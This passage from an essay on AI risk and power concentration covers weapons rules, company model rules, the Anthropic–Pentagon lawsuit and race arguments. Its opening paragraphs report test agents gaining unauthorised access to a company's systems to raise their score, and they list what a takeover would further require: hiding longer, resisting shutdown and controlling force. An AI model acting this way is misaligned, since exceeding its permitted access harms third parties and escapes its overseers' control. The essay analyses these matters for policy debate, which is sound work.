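This was not misuse, because no person ordered the attack or wanted it. OpenAI set the test, so one could argue that the agents were still serving a human purpose. But if that is enough to make a person responsible for the harm, the claim that AI harms only through its users means little more than that somebody switched it on, and it no longer follows that controlling the users is enough. The user in this case was the developer, and vetting it for bad intentions would not have prevented the attack. The agents broke into a company because that was useful for getting a better score, which didn't require an evolved lust for power.

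The attack was not an AI takeover, because the agents were not trying to rule anyone or keep lasting control of Hugging Face, and OpenAI remained in charge of its systems afterwards. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found no public example of a misaligned AI system seeking power, and called the evidence that future systems would do so "concerning but inconclusive". The agents came closer than anything she could cite, since they gained unauthorised access in order to pursue a goal that nobody wanted. To take over a country, they would also have had to hide for much longer, resist being shut down and gain control of physical force.

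## How the scenarios entered public debate and rules

Governments and AI companies have written many rules against AI-assisted weapons and very few against using AI to seize power. The influence of existential-risk writers on either kind of rule is hard to trace, because an official who worries about killer drones may never have read Drexler or Bostrom. In a few cases, though, letters, emails and court records show who took up which idea.

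### An open letter, a report and a charter

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter argued that such weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials. It warned that if any major power developed them, they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords. It said the weapons would be suited to tasks such as subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group, but it did not warn of human extinction.

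*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 colleagues, covered a wider range of attacks. Brundage and his colleagues argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. In one fictional scene, a cleaning robot in a finance ministry explodes when it recognises the minister. In another, police arrest a man because software has predicted that he will cause civil disruption. They wanted researchers to consider how others might misuse their work, and policymakers to consult researchers. They looked only about five years ahead, so a permanent world tyranny was outside their scope.

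Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, later co-founded Anthropic. Another co-author, Paul Scharre, had recently criticised *Slaughterbots*. Some of the people who wrote the report thus carried its concerns into AI companies, but this is not evidence that the report changed any law.

In September 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman that one of OpenAI's goals was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". He objected to a proposed company structure because it might allow Musk to become a dictator if he chose to. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The Charter doesn't define "unduly" or specify who would decide.

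### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. In 2019 they adopted eleven non-binding principles. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Many countries favour banning autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restricting the rest.

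Most governments want binding rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States joined Russia in opposing another resolution in 2025. The UN secretary-general had asked for a treaty by 2026, but none exists.

Even a successful treaty in Geneva might not restrain a ruler who used such weapons against his own citizens. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but its amended text excludes riots and other internal disturbances. It would not apply to a president who sent armed drones against demonstrators unless the violence grew into an armed conflict. Human-rights law would still apply, but a court might not be able to enforce it against him.

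### What the rules for AI models cover

The clearest rule against using AI to seize power is in the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how its model Claude should behave. It forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. Because AI could replace people who might refuse to take part in such a seizure, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as a soldier or official might, even if Anthropic makes the request.

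Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should judge legitimacy by considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, whether that power remains accountable, and whether the person is acting openly. These tests would catch an obvious coup more easily than a gradual one in which courts approve each step. Anthropic writes the constitution and trains Claude, so it could change both. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

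OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, addresses the danger less directly. The versions from late 2025 prohibit using the models for weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. Someone plotting to seize power would probably break one of these rules at some point, but quietly giving one official control of an army's software might not break any.

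Companies also publish safety frameworks that define which model capabilities require stronger safeguards. The 2025 frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automating AI research, but none set one for seizing power. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper by Shah and colleagues names the lock-in of a dictatorship as a danger but leaves it out of scope.

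AI rules in the European Union and California cover seizures of power less fully than other severe risks. The EU's 2025 code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act, requires signatories to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix lists concentration of power among other risks to consider. The Act itself exempts AI made solely for military or national-security purposes, which is where a coup would be most dangerous. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, so a bloodless coup would not count.

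| Rules | Mass-casualty weapons | Seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Forbids serious help | Forbids help |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, late 2025 | Forbids help | Forbids some of the likely methods |
| Company safety frameworks, 2025 | Set thresholds for safeguards | Set no threshold |
| EU code of practice | Requires an assessment | Lists concentration of power as a further risk to consider |
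| California's SB 53 | Covers them | Does not name it |

Part of the reason is that a model's knowledge of pathogens is easier to test. A tester can ask it questions and compare its answers with an expert's. Helping with a coup takes ordinary skills, such as writing software or planning logistics, and the same request may be innocent or criminal depending on who makes it, so a threshold based on what a model can do would miss this kind of help. But outside auditors could check models for secret loyalties, and rules could limit who controls military AI, so the difficulty of testing does not explain the whole gap.

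### Amodei's two essays

Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. In it, he treats the misuse of AI for destruction and for seizing power as separate dangers, and distinguishes both from the danger of AI systems acting on their own goals.

On destruction, he quotes Bill Joy's 2000 essay and worries most about biology. He argues that few people have both the ability and the wish to kill millions, because someone who can earn a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a future to lose. AI could give a disturbed loner the virologist's ability.

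He lists autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice as the main tools for seizing power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, but also about democracies, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include AI companies.

In June he turned to legislation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those four risks. Seizure of power is not among them, although the same essay warns of a "perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power". Amodei would address that danger through other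 laws:

- Autonomous weapons would have to respond to courts, legislation and senior officers. A court or legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to recognise legitimate authority.
- Nobody could use fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and he would ideally extend the ban to the police.
- Agencies could no longer get around privacy protections by buying Americans' personal data in bulk from companies.
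- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

He also wants AI companies to divide power internally more than other companies do, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

These laws would restrain a president with a drone army more than a chief executive with secretly loyal AI models. Mandatory tests could check for such loyalties, but Amodei does not explain why he leaves out this check. One reason for caution is that a vague test for "power-seeking" would give a president an excuse to block a company he disliked. Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism even in the four tests he proposes.

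He also has a commercial interest in the subject. Costly tests would burden small competitors more than Anthropic, and his proposal to deny advanced chips to China would hamper Chinese competitors. Warnings about AI's enormous power may also attract investors. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 after raising about $81.3 billion. This interest is a reason to check his arguments against evidence from people who do not stand to gain, though it does not show that the arguments are wrong.

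### Anthropic against the Pentagon

By the time of the June essay, Anthropic was already in court with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. They disagreed about whether the department could use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always excluded both uses. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

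In emails to the department, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. The emails mainly concerned AI errors and gaps in the law rather than coups. But the government's official record of its decision includes the January essay, which called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

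The government argued that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the rhetoric of "effective altruism", the movement to which many writers on existential risk belong. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes acting attorney general Todd Blanche as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

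This argument should matter to anyone who fears AI-enabled coups. Voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that could switch off an army's software would have great power over the state. Amodei himself writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

Most of the dates below come from the court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

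| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk" |
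| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington, D.C. |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the measures |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the department |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

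In March, Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that disagreeing with the government could make an American company a potential saboteur, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. Hegseth had also threatened to force the company to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which made little sense if he thought it dangerous. The day after the designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

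The appeals court disagreed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

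Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers risks from "any person". Lin's order still blocks the broader measures, including those taken by other agencies, but the department may exclude Claude from its own contracts. On 18 November, the government urged the full appeals court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

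The dispute tests two of the proposed safeguards against a coup, although nobody involved attempted one and the department asked only for lawful uses. The first is a contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce its two limits or see how the military was using Claude, so the limits would have worked only as long as the department honoured them.

The other safeguard is a model trained to refuse, since a user cannot ignore a refusal as easily as a contract. But the appeals court accepted Claude's built-in restrictions as grounds for excluding Anthropic, without any evidence of hostile intent. If the ruling stands, the department can lawfully choose whichever supplier's models refuse least. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised its concerns. At about the time of the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that it said ruled out domestic mass surveillance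 and kept people responsible for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

### Whether the scenarios distract from present harms

In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wrote that it distracted people with an imagined apocalypse and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the public with synthetic media. *Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that June. Lawmakers have limited time, and a company may prefer that they ask about future risks rather than its current treatment of workers.

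Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this criticism in a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Those who saw them became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which concerned people more throughout. The experiments measured only opinions shortly after people read the headlines, so the critics could still be right about how legislators spend their time or how foundations spend their money.

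The objection applies less to tyranny than to engineered plagues. Gebru and her colleagues listed the concentration of power as a present harm, and governments already use AI for surveillance. A law that stopped agencies from buying personal data in bulk would protect people now as well as under a future dictator. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, however, does little for someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm. The two groups could therefore support many of the same surveillance laws while competing for money and attention on other issues.

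### Whether they justify a race

Amodei argues that if AI could make repression permanent, it matters even more that the most powerful countries are democracies. He wants democracies to form a coalition, share advanced chips with each other and deny them to adversaries. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. His position is close to Drexler's 1986 argument that oppressive states must not take the lead.

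Critics reply that the race could cause the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They base the scenario partly on stories that Amodei has discussed. They judge that it would carry a low risk of misuse by outsiders but a high risk of losing control of AI, war, and harmful lock-in, including through an authoritarian power grab at home. They prefer an internationally coordinated halt, though they still rate its risk of bad lock-in as medium and admit it would be hard to implement.

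The disagreement depends on how much safety a country gives up by hurrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hurrying cuts the chance that a dictatorship takes the lead from 30% to 10%, and that permanent tyranny follows in 25% of cases where a dictatorship leads and 5% of cases where a democracy does. Hurrying then lowers the total risk of tyranny from 11% to 7%, so it is worthwhile only if it adds less than four percentage points to the risk of other, equally bad catastrophes, such as AI takeover. If the leading democracy were as likely as a dictatorship to become a permanent tyranny, hurrying would not reduce the risk of tyranny.

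Amodei responds that the coalition should also reject AI-powered repression at home, coordinate on safety, and admit any country that meets its standards, ideally the whole world. Export controls can slow a rival without forcing the leader to hurry, although the rival may respond by building its own chips. But his plan relies on democracies accepting limits on themselves, and in 2026 the American government blacklisted a company that insisted on two such limits.
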